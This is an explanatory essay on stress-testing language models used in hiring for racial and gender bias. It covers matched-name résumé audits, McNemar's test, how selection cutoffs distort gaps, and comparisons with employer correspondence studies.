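# Stress Testing AI Decision Systems in Situations Where Human Judgment Shows Racial or Gender Bias

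## What a bias stress test is and when human judgment is most biased

Employers, hospitals, police forces and lenders have begun to hand parts of their decisions to software. Much of that software runs on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply to written requests. The people who used to make these decisions alone have a long record of treating people unequally by race and gender. A bias stress test is an experiment to find out whether the software does the same.

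A hiring audit shows how a bias stress test works. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told each of fourteen language models to act as a hiring manager. The model received a real posting for an entry-level job and the profile of one invented candidate: school, degree, grades, past employers, job titles and time in each job. It had to answer with one word, yes or no, when asked whether the candidate should get a phone interview. In a separate request, it received the same posting and profile under another name. If the first candidate is Greg and the second is Jamal, two names from a well-known 2004 field experiment on American employers that supplied part of the audit's name lists, and the model answers yes for Greg and no for Jamal, either the name or chance made the difference, because nothing else in the request changed.

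Two such requests form a matched pair, which are two inputs identical except for one demographic cue, a detail that signals race or gender. The cue here is a name, but a tester can also use a stated label, a dialect, a college or a neighborhood. A bias stress test puts a decision system in a constructed situation where researchers have found that human decision-makers treat groups unequally, and measures whether the system does too. In hiring, the evidence of human bias comes from field experiments in which employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names.

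### Where the term comes from

Machine-learning researchers used the term "stress test" for something broader. They usually check a trained model by holding back some of the data during training and measuring how well the model predicts it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that many different models can pass this check equally well. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return any of these models. This is a problem because models with the same score on held-back data may behave very differently in use.

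D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, case counts show only how fast infections are growing. This growth rate equals β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average time a person stays infectious. A disease that spreads fast and passes quickly can produce the same early curve as one that spreads more slowly and lasts longer, but the forecasts of their peaks can differ by orders of magnitude. The researchers found the same problem in medical genetics. They built 1,000 versions of a score that predicts eye pressure from a person's genes, all about equally accurate for British people like those in the training data. Outside that population, the versions varied widely in accuracy, and their ranks were only weakly correlated with their ranks in the British group (0.135).

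The lesson carries over to hiring easily enough. Two screening models could match past hiring decisions equally well while only one of them reacts to names, and no accuracy figure would tell them apart. Somebody has to design inputs that bring the difference out, which is what D'Amour and colleagues mean by a stress test. They describe three kinds:

- A stratified evaluation splits the test data by subgroup and compares the results. One finding of this sort, which Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, include in a catalog of unfair systems, is that commercial programs for guessing gender misclassified Black women forty times more than white men.
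- A shifted evaluation changes the conditions, for instance by adding noise to images or switching the instrument that collects the data, and measures whether average performance holds up.
- A contrastive evaluation takes one input, changes a detail that should not matter, and checks whether the output changes.

Most bias stress tests are contrastive, and a matched pair is the smallest possible contrastive test. It isolates the cue, whereas the groups in a stratified comparison usually differ in other ways too, so a difference in results has several possible explanations. However, matched pairs are artificial, because the tester writes the cases and nobody knows in advance how closely they resemble the ones the system will handle in use. Researchers also still use stress tests in the broader sense, and *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists applications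 in medical imaging and clinical prediction.

Because of underspecification, a stress test result applies only to the particular model tested. D'Amour and colleagues found that models behaved differently even when they differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off the training, so a retrained version needs a new test. A result also applies only to the cases used, since a good score on one collection does not guarantee a good score on another. Lopez-Paz and colleagues therefore want every claim of fairness to come with the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" They want journalists, activists and a company's own ethics staff each to bring their own collection of cases.

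### When people's judgment is most biased

Much of the guidance on which cases a tester should write comes from a theory in social psychology called aversive racism. According to *On the Nature of Contemporary Prejudice* (Dovidio, Pearson and colleagues, 2008), many white Americans sincerely believe in equality but also hold negative feelings about Black people, often without being aware of them. Under this theory, such people will discriminate when the guidelines are vague, the evidence is ambiguous, or they can justify the decision by some other reason, but not when the right answer is obvious, because they would then notice that they were discriminating.

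An early experiment by two of the chapter's authors shows the pattern clearly. White participants witnessed an emergency. Those who thought they were the only witness helped Black and white victims equally often, over 85% of the time. Those who thought other people were also present had an excuse for doing nothing, and they helped 75% of white victims but 37.5% of Black victims. The chapter also describes a mock-jury experiment in which the defendant's race made no difference when all the evidence was admissible. When jurors also heard damaging evidence they were legally required to ignore, they became more inclined to convict a Black defendant but not a white one.

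Wide discretion matters for much the same reason, since a person who can choose which considerations count can find a respectable one to justify a biased decision. In *A Suppression Justification Approach to Prejudice in Resume Screening*, researchers in the Netherlands suggest that employers might prevent biased screening partly by removing opportunities for that kind of justification. Vela, Erondu and colleagues (2022) report in *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* that decision-makers under greater mental load are more likely to decide in a biased way. Time pressure also matters, and the best-known work on it concerns the decision to shoot.

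In 2000, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner published the experiment that most resembles a modern bias stress test. White participants evaluated a Black or white job candidate whose qualifications were strong, weak or ambiguous. Dovidio and Gaertner ran the study in 1988–89 and again ten years later. Participants' self-reported prejudice fell over that decade, but the pattern of their decisions did not change. The candidate's race made no difference when the qualifications were strong or weak, but participants gave the white candidate more support when the qualifications were ambiguous.

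*Aversive Bias Toward Gay Men?* (Aberson, 2003) shows how to construct an ambiguous candidate. The study adapted the materials for gay and heterosexual applicants for a job in HIV education. Each candidate answers an interview question about a student who has just learned that an ex-boyfriend tested positive for HIV. The strong candidate explains her options and offers the telephone number of the health center. The ambiguous candidate only offers the number. The weak candidate tells her that the matter is too personal and that she must talk to her parents.

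Aberson put the average effect in the original experiment at d = 0.65, meaning that the two groups' average ratings were 0.65 standard deviations apart. Given the spread of scores among his own participants, that would be about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, which is a large effect for files that differed only in race.

Later findings are mixed. Aberson found no significant bias among 195 students. In the ambiguous condition, they recommended 84% of the heterosexual candidates and 77% of the gay ones, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of about thirty. He had chosen that group size to detect an effect as big as the original, so his result is evidence against a large bias but does not rule out a modest one. It also concerns a different group, and he thought the theory might not extend to it. *Gender and race effects on job candidate evaluation over time* (Watkins, 2022)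 is closer to the original question. Its two experiments, with 661 people, used candidates who gave a very good, average or poor interview, and showed little sign of gender or race bias in hiring decisions overall. White participants did judge the average-performing man more favorably than the average-performing woman. There was no comparable pattern for race, where judgments depended on participants' scores on measures of racism. Education Week (2017) reported a study in which educators choosing members of an academic honor society accepted Black applicants at a higher rate than white ones.

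Research on helping better supports the general idea. Saucier, Miller and Doucet pooled 48 tests in *Differences in Helping Whites and Blacks* and found almost no discrimination on average (d = 0.03). Discrimination was more likely when participants could attribute a refusal to something other than race, as when helping took longer. The theory still has defenders, and a 2024 handbook chapter, *Aversive Racism and Implicit Bias*, restates it. On this evidence, ambiguity is a sensible guide to where a tester should look, but the 2000 experiment is too isolated a result to use as a measure of how biased people are.

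The psychological theory is about people protecting their self-image, which a résumé-screening program doesn't have. Language models may still absorb the pattern from the human-written text they learn from. Whatever the cause, a slight bias against a name won't turn a yes into a no for an outstanding candidate, but it might for a borderline one. So even a tester who rejects the theory of aversive racism has reason to write close cases.

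### How researchers build a test

A bias stress test begins with a documented human bias, and the evidence for that bias is worth rechecking. *REVERSAL*, written by one of the researchers who repeated a very influential experiment on hiring in science, reports that the original found bias against women, while three much larger experiments with nearly identical methods found bias against men. A tester who had relied on the original could still learn whether a model favors one gender, but could no longer say that the model had picked up a known human bias.

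The case itself should be close enough to the decision threshold that the answer could go either way. If a model approves 99% of candidates, there is little room for a gap between groups to appear, however biased the model is.

The tester then picks a cue, which can fail in two ways. Participants may miss it. Only 85.6% of Aberson's participants could correctly say whether the candidate they had read about was gay or heterosexual. The cue may also carry information relevant to the job. Participants might have assumed that a gay man knows more about HIV, which would have raised his ratings and hidden a bias. Aberson checked for this by asking separately how qualified the candidate was, and the averages were almost the same (6.4 for gay candidates and 6.6 for heterosexual ones).

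Everything else in the file has to stay fixed. Gao and colleagues fault a 2023 test of language models for using real résumés whose owners also differed in education and experience. Language models are easier to test this way than people. A person who saw the same file under two names would guess the purpose at once, so Dovidio and Gaertner had to compare different people's judgments of the Black and white candidates. A language model can judge both versions in separate requests, with no memory of the first.

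The answer format affects what a stress test can detect. A 0-to-10 rating can reveal a slight bias that never changes a decision, while a yes or no records only the decision. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and they turned off reasoning in models that can reason at length before answering. Their results therefore describe models that answer immediately, and a company that lets its model reason first might see different results.

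The tester then repeats the test many times, partly to get a large sample. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 job postings with four pairs each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Repetition is also needed because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a yes one time and a no the next. A program that ignored the file and tossed a coin would give different answers in half of all matched pairs. To measure this randomness, the tester runs the same input again unchanged and counts how often the decision changes. That rate is the instability floor, and changes in matched pairs are evidence of bias only to the extent that they exceed it or lean toward one group. Gao and colleagues instead dealt with the randomness by setting the models to always pick the most probable word.

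What remains is to compare the answers, and there are two numbers to keep apart. The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the decision changes when the cue changes. The gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favorable decisions, in percentage points. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the decision changed in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. In 953 of those pairs the candidate with the white-sounding name got the interview, and in 443 the candidate with the Black-sounding name did. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 points favoring white candidates. (No newer model in the audit showed a significant gap in that direction.)

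To judge whether so lopsided a split could be luck, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where the decision changed. If *b* of them went one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

When a model has no lean, this number exceeds 3.84 only about one time in twenty. For GPT-3.5-turbo it comes to about 186.

### Equal treatment and unequal results

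A matched pair is good at detecting what lawyers call disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of group membership. It can entirely miss disparate impact, which occurs when a rule disadvantages a group, whatever anyone intended. Either can occur without the other, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a screening program rejects every applicant whose résumé has a break in employment of more than a year, and advances the rest. A hundred men and a hundred women apply. Twenty of the men have such a break, as do fifty of the women, many of whom stopped work to raise children. A tester runs all 200 résumés twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The program never reads names, so it gives each résumé the same answer both times. The flip rate is zero, and so is the gap between the results for men's and women's names. Yet among the real applicants,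 the program advances 80 men and 50 women, a gap of 30 percentage points favoring men. The women's selection rate is 62.5% of the men's, a ratio that is relevant under American employment law.

Whether the program is unfair depends partly on whether a break in employment predicts how well a person will do the job, which a matched pair cannot show. If it doesn't, the program rejects half the women for no good reason, but if it is a strong predictor, the employer at least has an argument for the rule. A model could also learn such a rule from past decisions without anyone writing it. Gao and colleagues cite research on credit in which machine-learning models made predictions more accurate but also widened disparities between racial groups, because accuracy improved more for some groups than for others.

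Comparing selection rates is not a substitute for testing with pairs, because equal rates are easy to reach in bad ways. Lopez-Paz and colleagues note that a court could satisfy a rule of equal outcomes by tossing a coin for each defendant. Vela and colleagues define discrimination to include both inequitable treatment and inequitable impact, and a tester who cares about both will have to measure both.

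People who cite bias stress tests tend to infer that a system is unfair if the test finds a gap and fair if it doesn't. Inferring unfairness from a gap assumes that the cue was irrelevant to the decision and that the system handles similar cases, in the same format, in actual use. Finding no gap doesn't establish that a system is fair, because the program in the example would show none while turning away half the women who applied. A biased system might also show no gap if its testers used too few cases to detect a modest bias, or chose candidates so strong that no person or machine would have rejected them.

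## Résumé screening with matched names

Economists have sent fictitious job applications to real employers for decades, so hiring offers an unusually good record of human bias to compare with a model's. They usually run correspondence tests, in which they submit matched applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, most often the name, and compare the employers' decisions.

### How employers respond to the names

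Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés. The jobs were in sales, clerical work, administrative support and customer service. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome because many people did not take them for Black names, even though the birth records showed that they were. For most advertisements they sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and put a Black-sounding name on one of each pair.

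Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. This is a gap of 3.2 points, or about 50% more callbacks. An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 points, so a white-sounding name helped about as much as eight more years of experience.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the largest American experiment of this kind. The researchers sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. Within thirty days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap of 2.1 points is only 9% of the Black contact rate. The two experiments found fairly similar gaps in points, but the gaps look very different as percentages of the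 Black contact rate, mainly because employers contacted far more applicants in the second.

In this experiment, the 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because companies that favored men offset those that favored women.

A name can also suggest social class, and employers might be reacting to that. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who gave their children that name. Kline and colleagues could not detect any difference in callback rates between individual first names within the same race and sex. These results make race the more likely explanation, although neither experiment provides much evidence about Black applicants whose names don't signal their race.

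These human tests are looser than matched pairs because both teams put names at random on different résumés and relied on large numbers to even out the differences. The teams could measure a gap across many employers, but they could not determine whether a different name would have changed a particular rejection, as a tester with matched pairs can.

### The same names in front of fourteen models

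Gao and colleagues took their names from these two experiments and followed Kline and colleagues' procedure for building the résumés. They sampled 6,007 postings to match the same mix of large companies and dropped one for missing data. Each posting gave only the company, job title, location and date, with no list of duties or requirements, so the models had less information about each job than an applicant would. The newest model dates from April 2026. Several are the small, cheap versions in their families, which an employer screening thousands of résumés might well choose.

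Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white names, by 2.12 points. Gao and colleagues say this exceeds the 1.6-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. But Kline and colleagues' own headline figure is 2.1 points, practically the same as the model's gap.

Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are weak enough that they disappear after a correction for testing fourteen models at once. The gender results look similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, ten later models favored women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. (The gender test covered thirteen models, with 48,048 pairs each.)

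The table shows nine of the models. The yes rates and flip rates come from the race test, and "none" means no statistically significant gap.

| Model | Released | Yes rate | Flip rate | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 5.8% | 2.12, favoring white | 1.92, favoring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | 9.5% | none | 5.80, favoring women |
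| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 3.8% | 0.61, favoring Black | 1.85, favoring women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | 15.2% | 3.01, favoring Black | 0.84, favoring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 9.2% | 1.04, favoring Black | 2.12, favoring women |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | 11.7% | none | 0.68, favoring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | 7.4% | none | none |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | 2.3% | 0.67, favoring Black | 0.18, favoring women |
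| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 5.9% | 1.60, favoring Black | 0.67, favoring women |

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, when its developer teaches it how to respond. They argue that the early model reproduced the bias in that text, that post-training pushed later models too far the other way, and that better methods have since brought models closer to neutral.

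This may be right, but their design doesn't test it, because the models differ in size, training data and maker as well as in post-training. A test would compare the same model before and after post-training. Only one of the models dates from before 2024, so the evidence for one side of the reversal is a single model. The return to neutrality fits OpenAI's models, but GLM-5.1, the newest in the audit, has the second-largest gap favoring Black names. Gao and colleagues also argue that race and gender gaps are correlated across models, as they would be if both came from the same training. Their published figures give a correlation of about 0.31, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the later models show no such relationship.

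Other researchers have also found that models favor women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports this preference in five models that evaluated candidates in a Japanese corporate setting, even when instructed to disregard name and gender. This paper, too, states that its design cannot show whether post-training is the cause.

A model may favor women in one decision and men in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 3%. GPT-4o-mini, which favored women when Gao and colleagues asked it about interviews, estimated $899 more for the men here. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" against "people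 manager". When Keita and colleagues used the same wording for both versions of 300 of the résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but of only one when they acted as a senior expert.

In an older study, from 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models preferred white-associated names over Black-associated ones in 85% of tests. This figure shouldn't be compared with a gap of one or two points in interview decisions, although it looks like much more bias against Black applicants. It describes how three models of the time ranked résumés, and it counts how often one group came out ahead, not by how much.

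### Why only the changed decisions count

In a matched-pair test, the pairs in which both candidates get the same answer have no effect on the gap. Suppose that out of *N* pairs, both candidates get a yes in *a* pairs, only the white-named candidate does in *b*, and only the Black-named candidate does in *c*. The white yes rate is (*a* + *b*)/*N* and the Black yes rate is (*a* + *c*)/*N*. Subtract one from the other and *a* drops out:

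gap = (*b* − *c*)/*N*.

The same pairs explain why McNemar's statistic was as high as 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo. If the model favored neither side, each changed decision would be equally likely to go either way. With 1,396 changed decisions, we'd expect 698 on each side, give or take about 19 (half the square root of 1,396). The model favored white names 953 times, which is 255 more than expected and almost fourteen times the usual variation. The test squares this ratio, after a small correction for counts being whole numbers.

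The flip rate and the gap need separate attention, as the later models' results show. Gemma-4-31B changed its decision in only 547 pairs, but 354 of those favored the Black name and 193 the white name. The statistic is about 47, far above the threshold of 3.84, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini changed its decision in 1,775 pairs, more than three times as many, but these split 904 to 871, and the statistic is only 0.6, below the threshold.

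Gao and colleagues publish only averages and did not run the same profile twice to measure an instability floor, so their figures don't show whether GPT-5.4-mini is the fairer of the two models. It could have opposite biases that cancel out, like the companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment, perhaps favoring white names for some jobs and Black names for others. The changes in its decisions could also be close to random. In either case, a rejection that depends on the name is arbitrary for the individual applicant.

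Some critics of hiring audits emphasize the pairs that employers treated alike. In *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), the economist James Heckman reviewed three audits from the early 1990s in which pairs of trained testers, one Black and one white, applied for jobs in person. He pointed out that employers in Chicago and Denver treated both testers alike about 86% of the time, and he thought that only a zealot could see pervasive discrimination in such data.

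But in most of these cases, equal treatment meant that neither tester got the job. That happened in 75% of the Chicago audits, and in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. When an employer rejects everyone, we can't tell which applicant they would have preferred. Among the advertisements that did produce a callback, employers favored the white names in about half and the Black names in a fifth.

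Applying McNemar's test to Heckman's own table supports a more mixed conclusion. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 46 audits and only the Black tester in 14, which gives a statistic of 16. Chicago's split of 19 to 9 gives 2.9, which is not significant. Denver's results favored the Black testers by 12 to 7, but a single pair of testers supplied ten of those 12 cases, so something about those two people may explain them, a problem that paper applications avoid.

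### How the cutoff changes the gap

The size of a gap also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose a program's scores for ordinary candidates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a favored name adds 0.1. If the program accepts everyone above the ordinary candidates' mean, 50.0% of ordinary candidates and 54.0% of favored ones get through, a gap of 4 percentage points. If it accepts only those more than two standard deviations above that mean, the rates are 2.3% and 2.9%, a gap of 0.6 points. The bias in the scores is the same in both cases, but fewer candidates are close enough to the higher cutoff for a small bonus to matter.

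Reporting the gap as a ratio doesn't solve this, because the ratio grows as the cutoff rises, while the gap in percentage points shrinks. Favored candidates are 8% more likely to pass at the low cutoff and about 26% more likely at the high one. Someone who wants a bias to look small can therefore quote the ratio when most candidates pass and the percentage-point gap when few do.

We can work backwards from each gap to estimate how far a name would have to shift the score to produce it. The estimates are rough because we assume the scores are normally distributed.

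| Decision-maker | Gap, in points | Implied shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan | 3.2, favoring white | 0.22 |
| Employers, Kline and colleagues | 2.1, favoring white | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favoring white | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01, favoring Black | 0.08 |

GPT-3.5-turbo has the same gap in percentage points as the employers in Kline and colleagues' study, but its bias is nearly twice as large on this scale. The model answered yes for 91% of candidates, so relatively few were near its cutoff. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap in the audit, but the names had a stronger effect on GPT-3.5-turbo.

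This is a reason to read every gap together with the yes rate. GPT-oss-120b's yes rate was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the instructions were the same and the profiles were built the same way. Gao and colleagues do not explain this puzzling difference. Until someone does, I would put little weight on that model's lack of a racial gap.

### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

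The cutoff causes a deeper problem, which Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised in 1993. An employer cares about some qualities that a résumé doesn't show. Suppose these hidden qualities have the same average in two groups but vary more in one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 compared with 1 in the other. The employer knows this, applies the same cutoff to everyone, and has nothing against either group.

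If a tester sends out matched résumés that fall one unit short of the cutoff, the employer will want only candidates whose hidden qualities make up the difference. About 25% of the group whose hidden qualities vary more will meet the cutoff, compared with 16% of the other group. If the résumés are one unit above the cutoff instead, hidden weaknesses can disqualify candidates, and the rates become 75% and 84%. The more varied group is therefore 9 points ahead in the first test and 9 points behind in the second. Heckman concluded that an audit can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists, depending on the résumé quality researchers choose, which they rarely report.

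David Neumark published a reply in 2012. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, accepts the objection but shows that a tester can get around it by sending résumés of different quality. In his model, the chances of a callback are

- Φ(*βX* − *c*) for a white applicant, and
- Φ((*βX* + *γ* − *c*)/*σ*) for a Black applicant.

Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. *X* is the quality of the résumé, *β* is how much quality counts, and *c* is the cutoff. *γ* is the effect of a Black name, which is negative if employers discriminate. *σ* is the spread of hidden qualities among Black applicants relative to white ones.

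Separating *γ* from *σ* requires résumés of varying quality. A better résumé raises the term in brackets by *β* for white applicants and by *β*/*σ* for Black applicants, so the ratio of the two increases gives *σ*, and *γ* follows. The method assumes that employers value a given credential equally in both groups and that the hidden qualities are normally distributed.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent both stronger and weaker résumés, so their data happened to suit this method. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. This appears to contradict the theory of aversive racism, which predicts less discrimination against strong candidates, though the stronger résumés were only modestly better. Neumark's model offers another explanation, that employers are more uncertain about applicants with Black names and so respond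 less to the quality of their résumés.

His estimates of *σ* ranged from 1.15 to 1.37. Allowing for this raised the penalty for a Black name from about 3 points in the simple analysis to between 5 and 9. The estimates are imprecise, and *σ* was not significantly different from 1, but they suggest that Heckman and Siegelman's problem, if it affected this experiment at all, made discrimination look smaller than it was.

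The objection also applies to language models. A model might give less weight to a good degree under one name than under another, in which case the direction of the gap would depend on how strong the tester's candidates were. Gao and colleagues' profiles varied in degree, grades and work history, so it should be possible to check for this in their data, but they report only the overall gap for each model. Anyone designing a new test would do well to write weak, middling and strong versions of every résumé and report the gap at each level.

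### Whether the model can judge a résumé at all

A model whose output doesn't depend on the candidate will also show no gap. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested for this in a two-part audit of eight AI platforms, using the free versions that a hiring manager might open in a browser. Some platforms offered both a fast and a slow model, so the audit covered thirteen models.

In the first part, each model rated three résumés from 1 to 100, under names that suggested a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman, and with no name. The results followed no consistent pattern. Google's fast Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower under any name than with no name, while Anthropic's fast Claude model rated a highly qualified one higher under any name. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Thirteen models, six groups and three résumés make 234 comparisons, and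 about twelve of them would look significant at the 5% level even if names had no effect on any model's ratings. The fast version of xAI's Grok appeared to be among the least biased.

The second part tested the models' competence. Webster submitted each nameless résumé for the two jobs it didn't fit. For a job in human resources, the fast ChatGPT model gave the human resources résumé 83 out of 100, a fraud-team manager's 61 and a finance manager's 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Webster then applied for a finance director job with the résumé of a waiter who had overheard customers discussing working capital and other financial matters. ChatGPT identified the application as a joke and gave it 9, while Grok gave it 92.

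Grok's even-handedness in the first part is therefore only weak evidence in its favor. It may really have ignored the names, but it also ignored most of what matters about a candidate, so its result doesn't show how a more capable version would treat names. Webster writes that "some models" have this problem, but Grok is the only clear case in the audit, although the slow version of Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, was also fooled by the waiter's résumé. Competence did not guarantee neutrality either, since Gemini's fast model was not fooled by that résumé but still reacted to names.

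Grok passed an easier competence check in the first part, where all thirteen models gave significantly different ratings to the three résumés, each submitted for its own job, but it failed when the applications were mismatched. A useful check therefore includes candidates who look respectable but are wrong for the job, and uses the same instructions and answer format as the bias test. If a model accepts such candidates about as often as suitable ones, an employer can learn very little from the absence of a gap.

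Few audits check whether the model can competently judge a candidate's suitability. Webster notes that Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who tested models on applications for teaching jobs, explicitly left competence aside. Gao and colleagues did not check it either, and they gave their models only a job title and a company name to judge suitability by. More detail about the company can change the result, even in models that show no gap without it.

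## Hiring tests with company details and repeated decisions

Matched-pair tests usually give the model only a candidate and a line or two about the job. An employer would probably describe the company and specify how selective to be. If the system keeps records of earlier hires, the model might also see how those people performed. Both kinds of information can change how a model treats two candidates who differ only in name.

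### The same résumés with a real company attached

In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues tested language models on short, invented decisions, such as whether to hire someone or give them credit. They indicated race and gender either by stating them or through names and pronouns. Telling the model that these characteristics must not influence the decision removed most of the bias. Another team got the same result that year with real résumés. Employers could easily use this fix because it only requires adding a sentence to the request.

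Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether an instruction against bias still works when the hiring request is more realistic. They made versions of more than a hundred real information technology résumés, giving each Black and white names and male and female pronouns. Eight models decided whether to interview each candidate. Every request included one of four instructions against bias. One was a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal, while another, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, forbade discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups.

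Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, usually the location of the job, and a description of the company's culture copied from its careers page. Meta's description is several hundred words long and covers moving fast, taking risks and respecting colleagues. In some requests they also added a selective rule, telling the model that more than 200 people had applied, that only ten could have an interview, and that it should accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

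Without the company details, racial gaps averaged less than 2 points. With Meta's details, all seven models tested this way favored Black candidates, by 2 to 12 points. They also favored women, mostly by smaller margins. (GPT-4o had already favored women by 3.9 points without the details, so the instructions had not fully worked on it even then.) The gaps ran in the same direction with General Motors' and Palantir's details. They also did for most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' audit, where the largest racial gap was only 3 points.

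Karvonen and Marks deleted the section of Meta's page that praises diversity and found gaps of similar size. This rules out the most explicit language as the cause of the gaps, but perhaps not every hint, because the remaining text still had slogans like "Serve everyone".

Developers have since replaced all eight models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. The results describe models from mid-2025, so an employer can't infer from them how large the gap would be in a current model. Later null results, which the section on aid requests covers, are a reason not to assume that the gap persists.

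### How much of the change is a higher bar

Meta's description made the models more selective as well as more biased, and a change in the cutoff for acceptance can by itself change the gap in acceptance rates. The published rates allow a rough check for this effect. The table below averages them over the four instructions. Its last column uses the previous section's method to estimate how much a Black name would have to raise a candidate's score to produce the gap. In each column, the first figure is without company details and the second is with Meta's.

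| Model | Yes rate | Race gap favoring Black candidates, in points | Implied shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% → 40% | 1.9 → 11.6 | 0.09 → 0.30 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% → 53% | −0.7 → 10.3 | −0.03 → 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 68% | 1.1 → 8.9 | 0.05 → 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% → 49% | 0.5 → 8.4 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% → 59% | 1.1 → 6.6 | 0.04 → 0.17 |
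| Gemma-3 27B | 93% → 83% | 0.5 → 3.8 | 0.03 → 0.15 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% → 80% | 0.5 → 2.1 | 0.05 → 0.08 |

If names had kept the same small effect on Mistral's scores, the drop in its yes rate would have raised the gap from 1.9 points to about 3.4. The actual gap was 11.6, so most of the increase came from names having a larger effect on the scores. The same is true of most other models. For Gemma-2 27B, the gap grew only slightly, and the drop in the yes rate explains about half of that increase.

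It is still unclear what in the added text caused the reaction. Karvonen and Marks added the name, the locations and the culture description together, which also made the request much longer. A control with an equally long but irrelevant text would show whether the content mattered at all.

### Whether more detail always means more bias

Karvonen and Marks conclude that testers should make their cases more realistic, which seems right, but in their results added detail did not always reveal more bias. Three of the four models they tested had smaller racial gaps with General Motors' description and the selective rule than with Meta's description alone. Mistral's gap fell from 11.6 points to 5.8. Even with the rule, Mistral accepted about 65% of candidates and Gemma-3 27B about 77%, so a tester who adds a "top 10%" rule should check the yes rate before assuming that the model followed it.

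Karvonen and Marks report that the gap with Meta's description vanished when models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, and returned when the selective rule was added. This fits Gemini, whose gap was almost zero with reasoning and about 7 points with the rule added. But GPT-4o's gap was 3.9 points with reasoning and 4.6 with the rule added, while its yes rate fell from 80% to 20%. The implied shifts are 0.14 and 0.17, compared with 0.17 when it answered immediately, so neither the reasoning nor the rule seems to have changed GPT-4o's bias much.

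Some other fairly detailed tests have found little bias on average. Karvonen and Marks cite a large 2025 test by Jiafu An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1 or 2 points. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) varied the description of the project a candidate would work on and found minimal average discrimination against minority groups. However, signs of a candidate's productivity counted for more in some demographic groups than in others. An average gap can miss such differences, which Neumark's method addresses.

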